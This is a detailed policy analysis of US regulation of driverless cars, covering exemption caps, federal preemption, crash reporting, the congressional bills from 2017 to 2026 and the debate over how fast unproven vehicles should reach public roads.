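# Exemption caps, federal preemption and crash reporting: how the United States let unproven driverless cars onto the road, and what carries over to frontier AI

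## How US law treats a car that drives itself

A driverless car uses hardware and software to do all the driving, without relying on a person to watch the road. Companies run these cars as taxis in several American cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The leading operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. The federal rules for these cars come mostly from a 1966 statute and from safety standards that officials wrote with a human driver in mind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, administers these rules. Congress has debated bills written for driverless cars since 2017 but has not enacted one.

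The industry and NHTSA both describe automation with a scale from SAE International, an engineering society, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains the scale in detail. Up to Level 2, the car may steer and control its speed at the same time, but a person is still driving and must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving within narrow conditions, and a person must take over when those conditions end. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) gives the example of a Mercedes-Benz system that works on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. Robotaxis run at Level 4, where nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within its set area and conditions. A Level 5 car could drive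 anywhere, but no company has deployed one. The term "automated driving system", or ADS, covers Levels 3 to 5.

### Certification by the maker, enforcement by the agency

In many countries, a manufacturer needs "type approval", an official sign-off on the design, before it can sell a vehicle. The US government does not require approval before sale, as NHTSA stressed in a statement on the future of automotive technology. Instead, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act) relies on self-certification by manufacturers.

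NHTSA writes binding rules called the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). By statute, each standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms. The standards cover a fairly small part of the vehicle, including brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns, and NHTSA (2020) describes them as minimum requirements. The agency nonetheless credits them with saving 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019.

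A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets every applicable standard and may then sell it. NHTSA does not have to inspect the car first. In a guide to its regulatory tools, NHTSA tells companies that they need to ask about a new technology only when it will not comply with a standard or when compliance might be in question. A company unsure about compliance can request a letter of interpretation, which can clarify a rule but not change it. NHTSA aims to answer simple queries about automated driving within 60 days and harder ones within 90. A company that knows its vehicle does not comply can petition for a temporary exemption or ask NHTSA to amend the standard, though amending the standard generally takes longest.

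Under self-certification, a company can in principle certify a car on which NHTSA cannot run the official test, for instance because the procedure has a test driver turn a steering wheel that the car lacks. The test procedures in the standards apply to NHTSA's own compliance checks, and a manufacturer does not have to design its vehicle so that the agency can carry them out. NHTSA reaffirmed this in its 2020 notice.

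NHTSA's enforcement starts once vehicles are on the road. It tests some of them and hears of problems from owners, dealers, police and manufacturers. It may then open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months. If it finds a breach of a standard, or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order a recall, and the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the repair. NHTSA can use its power over defects against dangers that no standard covers, which makes that power the main federal control over how an automated car drives.

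The recall power has had real effects. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 over a software error, and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, recalled nearly 1,200 that August to close a federal investigation. Because the repair can be an over-the-air software update, a recall can change how a whole fleet drives without any car visiting a garage. More recently, Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after its vehicles drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In that case, as in most, the remedy came after the cars had driven badly on public roads.

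### Federal vehicles, state drivers

The federal government and the states have traditionally divided road safety between them. In its 2017 guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, NHTSA kept responsibility for vehicle design and performance and left human drivers and vehicle operation to the states. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect cars and make the rules on insurance and liability. The Safety Act supports this division with a preemption clause, under which federal law displaces state law. Where a federal standard governs an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep only an identical standard.

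With an ordinary car, federal and state roles are easy to separate. NHTSA sets the requirements for the brakes, and the state tests whether the driver knows when to use them. An automated driving system is equipment that a manufacturer installs, which puts it on the federal side, but it also decides when to brake, a skill that states test in human drivers. Both governments can therefore plausibly claim authority over it. Because NHTSA has written no standard for these systems, the preemption clause has so far left the states a good deal of room to regulate them.

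By February 2026, 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The laws differ on whether a company may run its cars commercially or only test them, whether a backup driver must sit inside, and how a company gets a permit. Vincent (2021) described a "patchwork" of state regulations filling the void left by the lack of federal rules for the "driver". Federal officials now cite the patchwork of state laws as one reason for a planned federal rule, in the regulatory agenda on the website of OMB, the White House budget office.

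### No federal standard for driving

No federal standard governs how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA acknowledged this in its January 2025 proposal, noting that a vehicle that meets all the existing standards can generally carry such a system without the agency's approval, provided the company also obeys state and local law.

Whether a self-driving car needs a federal exemption depends on its equipment, not on how well its software drives, so two cars that run the same software can be treated differently. If a company adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary production car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and does the work properly, the car still meets the federal standards. The company needs no federal permission to send it out with nobody in the driver's seat. A car built without pedals or mirrors fails standards that assume a driver, so its maker needs an exemption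 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under the main grounds, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

Most Level 4 fleets so far have been of the first kind, because their makers kept the manual controls. However, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in the interview in Claims Journal that the standards do not require a steering wheel, though they contain some indirect references to one.

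NHTSA has been trying to write a driving standard, on and off, since 2020, when its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* asked the public how the agency might define and assess the safety of automated driving systems. In its January 2025 proposal, it concluded that the data, methods and metrics for such a standard did not yet exist. In March 2026 it tried again and announced a rulemaking that it expects to produce one or more new standards, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The OMB agenda listed the rule at the earliest stage, with a first request for comment planned for October 2026. Morrison wants it finished before President Trump's term ends. The idea is to list "behavioral competencies", meaning things a car must be able to do in traffic, and to attach a test to each.

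Rules about equipment have moved faster. Proposals from the first half of 2026 would exempt cars without manual controls from requirements for gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters, and would no longer require a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, reported another batch of equipment proposals in October. The Congressional Research Service listed eleven rulemakings on automated vehicles in March 2026, and NHTSA had finished one of them, on protecting occupants in a crash.

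Officials can lift the wiper rule for a car in which nobody looks through the windshield faster than they can write a driving standard, because they only have to show that wipers do nothing for safety there. A driving standard needs an objective test that lets a manufacturer "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", as Morrison put it. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was still researching how to test and validate automated driving, with simulation and with augmented reality that mixes virtual objects into physical tests.

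In June 2026 the United States voted with China, Japan and Europe to adopt a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA had put out for comment called for manufacturers to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case seems unlikely to satisfy the Safety Act's requirement for objective tests, so the vote leaves open what an American standard would look like.

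### Exposure, harm per mile and what the regulator knows

Deployment risk is the harm one should expect from putting a system into use. For cars it is a product of two factors:

deployment risk = exposure × harm per mile

Exposure is the number of miles the cars drive on public roads. As a made-up example, if a company runs 2,500 cars for 40,000 miles each in a year, its exposure is 100 million miles. At one injury crash per million miles, the expected number of injury crashes that year is 100.

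An exemption cap reduces expected crashes by limiting how many driverless cars are on the road. Halving a fleet from 2,500 cars to 1,250 cuts expected crashes from 100 to 50, as long as each car drives no more than before. The cap counts vehicles, so a company can offset the reduction by running each one for longer hours. Regulators don't need to know the crash rate in advance for the cap to help. If the true rate turns out to be five crashes per million miles, the smaller fleet has 250 crashes instead of 500. But the cap also holds back cars that are safer than the human drivers they would replace.

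A permit or a performance standard limits harm per mile. A state that refuses to license software until its crash rate has halved also cuts the toll to 50, with the whole fleet on the road. But this works only if officials can tell good software from bad. An official who accepts a company's figure of one crash per million miles, when the true rate is five, allows all 500 crashes. In practice, permits often limit exposure too, since they can restrict where and when the cars run.

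A crash reporting order, such as the one NHTSA issued in 2021, gives the regulator information but does not immediately change either factor. Before that order, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from the press, local police or companies that chose to report them. Reports reduce harm only if someone acts on them, for example by opening an investigation that leads to a recall. The regulator also needs to know how many miles a fleet has driven, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a high crash count reflects dangerous vehicles or heavy use.

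Regulators call a car "unproven" when nobody has established its harm per mile, which may be high or low. In January 2025, NHTSA called the potential of automated driving "still largely unproven" and said that available tests could not conclusively determine a system's safety. Road miles provide limited evidence because the cars drive in limited areas and each software update may change how they perform. Staged release lets a company operate despite this uncertainty by opening the system to more places, riders or conditions in steps, each of which depends on the results of the previous one. The 2025 proposal had two such steps, the first for cars with trained staff ready to intervene and the second for cars without them. NHTSA later withdrew that programme but kept the principle for exempted vehicles. It can now attach an operational authorization to an exemption, a document that sets where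 and how the cars may run, so that a small low-speed service in one district can grow as the system improves.

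## The bills in Congress, 2017 to 2026

Members of Congress have proposed driverless car laws in almost every session since 2017. Most of the bills combined a higher exemption cap, which would let a company deploy more cars that do not meet federal standards, with a preemption clause, which would keep states from regulating how the cars are built or how they perform. The House passed one such bill, in September 2017, and the Senate has never passed any.

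### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017

In 2017, General Motors, Alphabet, Ford, Tesla and other companies were lobbying for a federal law that would override rules under consideration in California and elsewhere, according to a Reuters report published in Fortune, *Congress Just Pushed a Federal Self-Driving Car Law Closer to a Vote* (2017). On July 19, a House subcommittee chaired by Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, approved a draft by voice vote that would have raised the exemption cap from 2,500 to 100,000 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months (Automotive Fleet, *House Advances Self-Driving Car Bill*, 2017).

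Eight days later the full Energy and Commerce Committee approved a revised version, H.R. 3388, by 54 votes to 0. Despite the unanimous vote, the two parties had still been fighting over preemption and exemptions that week, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill* (2017). The negotiated text appeared online at about 10:30 the night before the committee met. Jan Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, had wanted to wait until September. Latta did not want positions to harden over the August recess, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, helped him win over her party.

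The revised bill would have raised the cap in steps, allowing each manufacturer up to 25,000 exempted vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the third and fourth. The four-year total would have been 275,000, compared with 10,000 under the existing cap.

These increases followed a fixed schedule, whereas each step of a staged release depends on the results of the last. A manufacturer's limit would have risen from 25,000 cars to 50,000 after a year even if its first cars had crashed often. The subcommittee's draft contained one check based on the cars' performance, which would have let the Department of Transportation suspend an exemption when a defect turned up in the exempted cars, until the company fixed it. The negotiators removed this check, leaving the department with its ordinary recall power. They also limited what an exemption could cover. For the first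 few years, a company could have used one to leave out the steering wheel but generally not to weaken the car's protection of people in a crash.

Manufacturers would also have had to send the department a letter assessing the safety of their systems. But the bill barred the department from making testing or deployment conditional on its review of the safety documents, so officials could not have blocked either because of a glaring problem in them. The crash reporting duty applied only to exempted vehicles, and only to crashes of which the manufacturer had "actual knowledge". A company that kept the steering wheels in its cars needed no exemption, so it would not have had to report crashes under that clause.

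The preemption clause would have barred state rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. States could still regulate matters such as registration, licensing, insurance and traffic, unless a rule amounted to an "unreasonable restriction" on the vehicles, a term the bill did not define. Democrats Doris Matsui and Yvette Clarke objected most strongly, and Clarke wanted the whole section removed, but both voted for the bill. The House passed it by voice vote on September 6, 2017.

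### The Senate bill and forced arbitration

John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored the Senate's counterpart, the AV START Act (S. 1885). They first proposed caps of 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 vehicles in successive years. The committee cut these to 15,000, 40,000 and 80,000 before approving the bill by voice vote in October 2017. The reduced caps totaled 135,000 vehicles per manufacturer over three years, against 175,000 in the House bill. The Senate bill would have required companies to file safety evaluation reports and barred states from regulating the subjects those reports covered. Both bills excluded heavy trucks, as the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had urged.

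Thune hoped to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any single senator can block, but several Democrats blocked it. In March 2018 five of them, Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal, Edward Markey, Kirsten Gillibrand and Tom Udall, wrote to the sponsors. Their main objection was that the bill would displace state safety rules even if NHTSA never wrote federal ones. Four days later an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death must have made it harder to ask for quick passage.

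Some Democrats also wanted the bill to ban forced arbitration, in which a company's terms of service require customers to give up the right to sue and take any dispute to a private arbitrator. Ride-hailing apps already had such clauses. Both bills contained a savings clause that preserved the right to bring injury lawsuits, but trial lawyers and their allies in the Senate argued that this would do little for a robotaxi passenger who had given up that right by tapping "accept". A pedestrian hit by the same car could still sue, because they had not agreed to the terms.

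The arbitration dispute mattered more than contract disputes usually do, because the bill would have overridden state performance rules while no federal driving standard existed. Lawsuits would then have been one of the few outside checks on how the cars drove, and arbitration would have taken many passengers' cases out of public view.

Thune could have brought the bill to the floor over the objections, but that would have taken several days of debate and 60 votes, and Republicans held 51 seats. In December 2018 Thune and Peters tried to attach a revised text to the year-end spending legislation. Congressional leaders left it out, and both the House and Senate bills died when that Congress ended in January 2019.

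### Attempts from 2019 to 2024

Staff of the House and Senate committees then worked on a joint bill and circulated parts of it to companies and safety groups in 2019 and early 2020, but no member introduced it. Latta reintroduced the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2020, too late in the session for it to advance.

In April 2021 Thune and Peters proposed an amendment to a science funding bill that would have raised the cap to 15,000 vehicles at first and eventually to 80,000, the same first and last figures as in 2017. Safety advocates complained that the proposal "fails to provide consumer protection", according to Hawkins, in *Congress resurrects push to allow thousands more autonomous vehicles on the road*. Trial lawyers and the Teamsters also opposed the amendment, and it was not added to the bill. Latta introduced his bill again that June. In 2023 a House subcommittee held a hearing on new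 drafts, but no vote followed.

### Two House bills in February 2026

The next serious attempt was tied to the highway bill. Congress funds roads and transit through a law renewed about every five years, and the current one was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A bill that cannot pass alone can sometimes pass as part of a law that Congress has to enact. The companies knew this, and Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reported that they were spending more on lobbying. Waymo and Tesla executives testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4.

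The next day House Republicans introduced two bills. Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sponsored the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which would renew NHTSA's safety programmes for five years. Latta sponsored a new SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which set out a framework for automated driving. A committee staff memo to members, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), described the two bills separately.

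The increase in the exemption cap from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 is in section 8 of Guthrie's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), although some accounts place it in the other bill. Section 8 would also have let an exemption last up to five years, so one manufacturer could have put out 450,000 vehicles under a single exemption. At present an exemption lasts two years on most grounds, and three for a manufacturer in financial hardship. If each car drives 40,000 miles a year, as in the earlier example, 90,000 cars drive 3.6 billion miles a year, compared with 100 million for 2,500 cars.

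Section 8 would also have given NHTSA one year to decide on a complete application, after which an undecided application would "be deemed approved". An understaffed agency that fell behind would therefore have granted exemptions by default. NHTSA could have stopped the clock only by telling the applicant in writing, within the year, what was missing from the application. The agency would also have had to issue guidance on how to show that a vehicle without some required equipment is as safe as one with it, for example through a risk assessment.

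Latta's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), does not mention the cap, which would stay at 2,500, but it would mean fewer cars needed an exemption. No federal standard could require controls that serve only a human driver in a Level 4 car whose passengers can order a safe stop and then get out. Such a car could then go on sale in any number without a steering wheel or pedals, provided it met the other standards. The bill might therefore have put more unconventional cars on the road than the one that multiplied the cap by 36.

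A manufacturer would need a safety case, instead of an exemption, for every automated driving system it sells. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, the hazard analysis and the criteria the company used to judge the result. It would also have to explain how the car detects pedestrians and cyclists, responds to school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys local traffic law and stops safely when it cannot continue. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to turn the safety case requirement into a safety standard.

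The manufacturer would write the safety case and conclude for itself that the system poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not approve it before sale. Self-certification, which now covers brakes and airbags, would in effect extend to driving. This requirement would go further than the 2017 bill's safety letter, which was little more than paperwork, because selling a system without a safety case would be illegal. A company with a weak safety case could still sell its cars until NHTSA read it and acted.

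The bill would also replace the federal crash reporting order for cars with automated driving. Companies would report any crash with a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user, if the system had been engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. Reports would be due 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the company learned of it, whichever was later. Companies would also report their mileage every quarter, but that duty would end five years after NHTSA issued the rule, possibly just as fleets were becoming large.

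Under the bill, states could no longer ban the sale of a system that has a safety case. They also could not require their own crash reports, although their transport agencies could see the federal data. They would keep their powers over traffic law, vehicle registration, inspections and insurance. Like the 2017 bills, this one preserves injury lawsuits and has no clause on arbitration.

Another provision would let NHTSA allow companies to carry paying passengers in test cars that do not meet the standards. The agency could limit the number of vehicles, the mileage, the revenue or the length of the test, separately for each jurisdiction, to keep testing from becoming "de facto deployment". A mileage limit would control exposure more directly than a cap on vehicles does.

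On February 10 the subcommittee approved Latta's bill by 12 votes to 11. Democrats had supported the 2017 bill unanimously in committee, but they opposed this one. Dingell, who had introduced the 2017 text with Latta, voted no.

Democrats also had a rival bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, which Markey and Blumenthal sponsored in the Senate. It would make manufacturers define the roads and conditions in which an automated system can drive safely, and bar the system from operating outside them. It would not raise the exemption cap, has no preemption clause, and has not advanced.

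### What the committee kept in May

The full House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act on May 21. Two days earlier, it had drawn up a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), whose table of contents has no section on exemptions. Unless members restored the 90,000 cap by amendment on May 21, the approved version leaves the cap at 2,500.

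The replacement absorbed seven of the eleven other bills that the subcommittee had taken up in February. Their provisions include a right for independent garages to get repair data, automatic braking that recognizes cyclists and pedestrians, and doors that open by hand when the power fails. The replacement also includes permanent daylight saving time and a requirement for AM radio in every vehicle. It left out Latta's bill and three others, and it has no section on safety cases, no crash data repository and no framework for automated driving.

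The remaining automation provisions are mostly about driver assistance (Level 2). The replacement has sections on what companies must tell buyers about partially automated cars, and it sets up a working group to explain to the public how these differ from self-driving cars. Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*, written for repair shop owners, covered the bill mainly as news about repair rights and recalls.

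### Driverless trucks in the highway bill

Cars and trucks ended up in separate bills in 2026, with quite different prospects, because different House committees are responsible for them. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee oversees how commercial trucks operate, through the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Vehicle design and safety standards belong to Energy and Commerce and to NHTSA.

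In May the Transportation Committee's chairman, Sam Graves, a Missouri Republican, and its senior Democrat, Rick Larsen of Washington state, announced a deal on a new highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. Trucking Dive reported that the bill included what they called the "first ever autonomous commercial motor vehicle framework". An earlier House bill, H.R. 4661, had proposed to override state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles.

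The framework would set federal safety requirements for driverless trucks and might displace at least some state and local rules, according to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. It would also settle an argument about warning beacons. When a truck breaks down, federal rules require the driver to set out triangles or flares on the road, but a truck with an empty cab has no one to do this. Developers want to use flashing lights mounted on the truck instead.

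The committee approved the bill on May 22 by 62 votes to 2. The full House had not voted, though some descriptions made it sound as if it had passed the truck framework. The committee's margin is weaker evidence of support for the framework than it looks, because the bill would also authorize $580 billion of federal spending over five years, and a member who wanted the road money had to accept the framework with it. Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), an opinion piece in favor of the truck provisions, described the margin as a signal to the industry.

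### After the September deadline

The highway bill's sponsors aimed to have it signed by September 30. In mid-July, Ogozalek reported that it would not reach the House floor until after the August recess (*Graves*, 2026). Two weeks later, Shelley Moore Capito, the senator in charge of the Senate's highway programmes, was planning to extend the old law inside a temporary spending bill (Ogozalek, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*, 2026). The House passed the temporary bill on September 1 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). By late September, the highway deadline had moved to December 11 (Obando, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, 2026). An extension continues the old law's programmes, so it included none of the new provisions on automated vehicles.

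The table sets out the main bills. The caps are per manufacturer in any 12 months.

| Bill | Exemption cap | State rules | Safety documents and reporting | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 (H.R. 3388) | 25,000, then 50,000, then 100,000 in years three and four | Bars rules on design, construction and performance | Safety assessment letters; crash reports for exempted cars only | Passed the House; died in the Senate |
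| AV START Act (S. 1885) | 15,000, then 40,000, then 80,000 | Bars rules on subjects in the companies' safety reports | Safety evaluation reports | Passed committee; no Senate floor vote |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) | Stays at 2,500, but fewer cars would need an exemption | Bars sales bans on systems with a safety case, and state crash reporting | Safety case, crash reports and quarterly mileage | Passed subcommittee 12–11; left out of the May package |
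| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), February text | 90,000 | No clause on automated driving | No new crash reports | Replaced in May |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, May text | Stays at 2,500 | No clause on automated driving | Consumer information on driver assistance | Passed committee; not law |
| Stay in Your Lane Act | Stays at 2,500 | No preemption | Manufacturers define where their systems can drive | No committee vote |
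| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), truck provisions | Does not apply | May displace some state and local rules | Federal safety requirements for driverless trucks | Passed committee 62–2; no floor vote |

Democrats won control of the House in the November 2026 elections. Transportation for America, an advocacy group, then started a petition asking the Transportation Committee to abandon the highway bill and start over. Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, rejected the idea. He told Politico "We just don't have the time" because the committee also had to deal with Federal Aviation Administration funding after a nationwide grounding of flights. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported the exchange on November 18, when the highway bill had still not gone beyond committee.

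Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. The truck framework has a better chance of returning than the higher cap for cars, since Larsen helped write the bill that contains it and does not intend to start from scratch. The higher cap had already dropped out of the legislation in May, when Republicans still controlled the House.

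## Three views of how unproven cars should reach the road

Much of the fight over these bills was about what should happen before a driverless car reaches a public road. Latta, Guthrie, the Transportation Department and most of the industry want one set of federal rules, exemptions for many more cars, and no separate state rules on design or performance. Consumer groups, unions and most of the Democrats involved would keep exemptions scarce and let states act until a federal standard for automated driving exists. A looser group of academics and policy researchers leans towards letting companies start small and expand as they build a record.

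The sides agree on more than the committee votes suggest. The industry supports a duty to write safety cases and a national crash database, and its critics say they don't oppose the technology. Streetsblog USA's *Senators Want to Sneak Safety Exemptions for Self-Driving Cars Into Law* (2018) attributed that position to Jason Levine, who then ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group fighting the Senate bill.

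### One national rule

Latta has argued for about ten years that separate state laws slow the industry down. "Right now you have 35 states" acting separately, he told an audience in March 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Rep. Latta Leads the Charge for Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. On another occasion, Transport Topics quoted his favorite illustration, a car that warns its passengers near every state line that it will soon return to manual mode.

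Companies object that rules differ from state to state. Aicha Evans runs Zoox, which has built a robotaxi without a steering wheel. At a federal forum in March 2026, she complained that Zoox has to go to each state and that each has "a slightly different requirement" (quoted in U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Hosts First-Ever National AV Safety Forum*, 2026). Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, told senators that the differing state rules leave companies uncertain (The Washington Times, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the patchwork harmful and wants a single national standard.

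Latta's state line example fits private cars and long-haul trucks better than robotaxis, which mostly stay within one metropolitan area. State laws may also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Ford, counts 26 states with laws that authorize deployment, fewer than Latta's 35 or the Congressional Research Service's 43, which includes laws of every kind. The association's chief executive, Farrah (2026), told senators in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* that many of these laws share common themes, such as obeying traffic rules and carrying insurance, and commended the states for passing them. He wants Congress to settle questions of design, construction and performance, which states cannot.

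Other parts of the industry want more. In March 2025 several trade groups, including the one that represents nearly all major carmakers, asked Duffy to make NHTSA the sole regulator of self-driving hardware, software and operation, according to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025). The states have always regulated operation, so this would move the traditional boundary between federal and state authority, which Farrah's version mostly keeps.

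The higher exemption cap matters less to the companies than one would expect. Guthrie's February bill would have raised the cap to 90,000, but Farrah, Waymo and Tesla did not ask for a higher cap in their written testimony to the Senate that same week. Farrah and Waymo asked instead for changes to the federal standards so that cars built to drive themselves would not need manual controls. Such cars would then need no exemption, so the cap would not apply to them. When Guthrie presented the May package, which no longer included the higher cap, he spoke about supply chains and national security, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup of 16 Bills* (2026).

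### Competition with China

Duffy introduced his department's policy in April 2025 by saying that the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate" (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework*, 2025). The argument is roughly that uniform rules let companies grow quickly, a large home market makes their cars cheaper and better, and countries that adopt the technology later will buy from whoever is ahead and copy its rules. Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña, warned in *Written Testimony* (2026) that Chinese companies will otherwise set the technical and safety standards for the rest of the world.

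Farrah told senators that more than 50 Chinese cities are testing automated vehicles, that Baidu runs about 1,700 of them, and that a 2020 national strategy calls for at least a fifth of new vehicles sold in 2030 to have Level 4 capabilities. Chinese firms also plan services in Singapore, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Farrah still described the United States as the current leader, and his figures support that. Pony.ai, one of the main Chinese operators, provides about 26,000 trips a week, while Waymo provides more than 400,000. Waymo reached that scale under the state laws that the industry wants Congress to override.

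The contest is also mostly about other countries' markets. Peña noted that a Commerce Department rule bans Chinese self-driving software in the United States from 2026, and Guthrie's package would ban Chinese vehicles as well. It is hard to say whether lighter rules at home would win customers in Abu Dhabi. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor in South Carolina who testified at the same hearing, doubts it. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he credited the industry's success to research the federal government paid for decades ago. He added that companies can choose among states, some preferring California for its certainty and others Texas for its flexibility, and that Waymo operates in both.

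Testifying for Tesla, Moravy (2026) told senators in *Testimony of Lars Moravy* that the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958 gave American aircraft makers the framework they needed to lead the world. This is an odd precedent for the bills Tesla supports, because the FAA approves an aircraft's design before the plane can carry passengers, and neither 2026 House bill would have had NHTSA approve how a car drives.

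### What waiting costs

The third argument for moving quickly is that driverless cars could prevent deaths. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and people who drink, text or fall asleep at the wheel cause many fatal crashes. If driverless cars are even slightly safer than human drivers, each year of delay means more deaths. Officials of both parties have made this point. Mark Rosekind, who led NHTSA under President Obama, asked in 2016 how many lives the country might lose by waiting for perfect cars.

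Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, tried to work out the answer. In a report called *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared a policy that lets people buy driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Stripped to its core, the calculation for any one year is:

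lives saved = deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. If driverless cars drive a tenth of the miles and are 10 percent safer, they save 400 lives a year. If they later drive 80 percent of the miles and are 90 percent safer, they save 28,800. These figures assume that total mileage stays the same and that the cars replace typical human driving. Nearly all of the benefit comes once the cars are both much safer and common, so early introduction helps mainly by bringing that time forward.

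Kalra and Groves let the inputs vary, including how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much more people drive, and whether ordinary cars get safer too. They ran 500 combinations. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Introduce early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
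| Safety at introduction, against human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars reach near perfection (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Two assumptions produce most of the gap. The first is that adoption takes decades and begins only when the cars go on sale, so a 20-year delay puts off widespread use by ten years, even though buyers then switch faster. The second is that the cars improve with driving experience, so a larger fleet improves sooner. In the long run, early introduction caused no net loss of life in any of the 500 scenarios, and in the short run it saved lives in most of them. In the scenarios where waiting did worst, the difference exceeded half a million deaths.

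The result is solid, but it addresses a narrower question than the one Congress faced. Each policy in the model starts with cars whose safety the regulator already knows, and the lowest starting point is 10 percent better than a human. The comparison does not cover releasing cars that might be worse than human drivers. Kalra herself pointed out that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety.

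Few of the industry's critics demand near perfection either. Consumer Reports' *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* (2026) asks that automated systems at least meet the standards of safe driving expected of people, which is close to RAND's early threshold. Consumer Reports and the industry mainly disagree about who should check that a car has met that standard. The concern about delay does apply to critics who would wait for a federal driving standard, since NHTSA has been working towards one since 2020 without result. If the cars are already much safer than human drivers, waiting means more deaths.

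Kalra also did not recommend allowing driverless cars on the road as soon as they were 10 percent safer than human drivers. She worried that a crash involving even a fairly safe car could set off a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. RAND said that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

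The industry also cites estimates of larger benefits than RAND's. Farrah quoted a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, which estimated that replacing 1.3 percent of California's drivers with automated vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and replacing 13 percent could have prevented 1,342. Ten times as many replacements save only about three times as many lives, which suggests that the calculation assumes the most dangerous drivers are replaced first. In practice, drunk drivers may not be among the first to switch.

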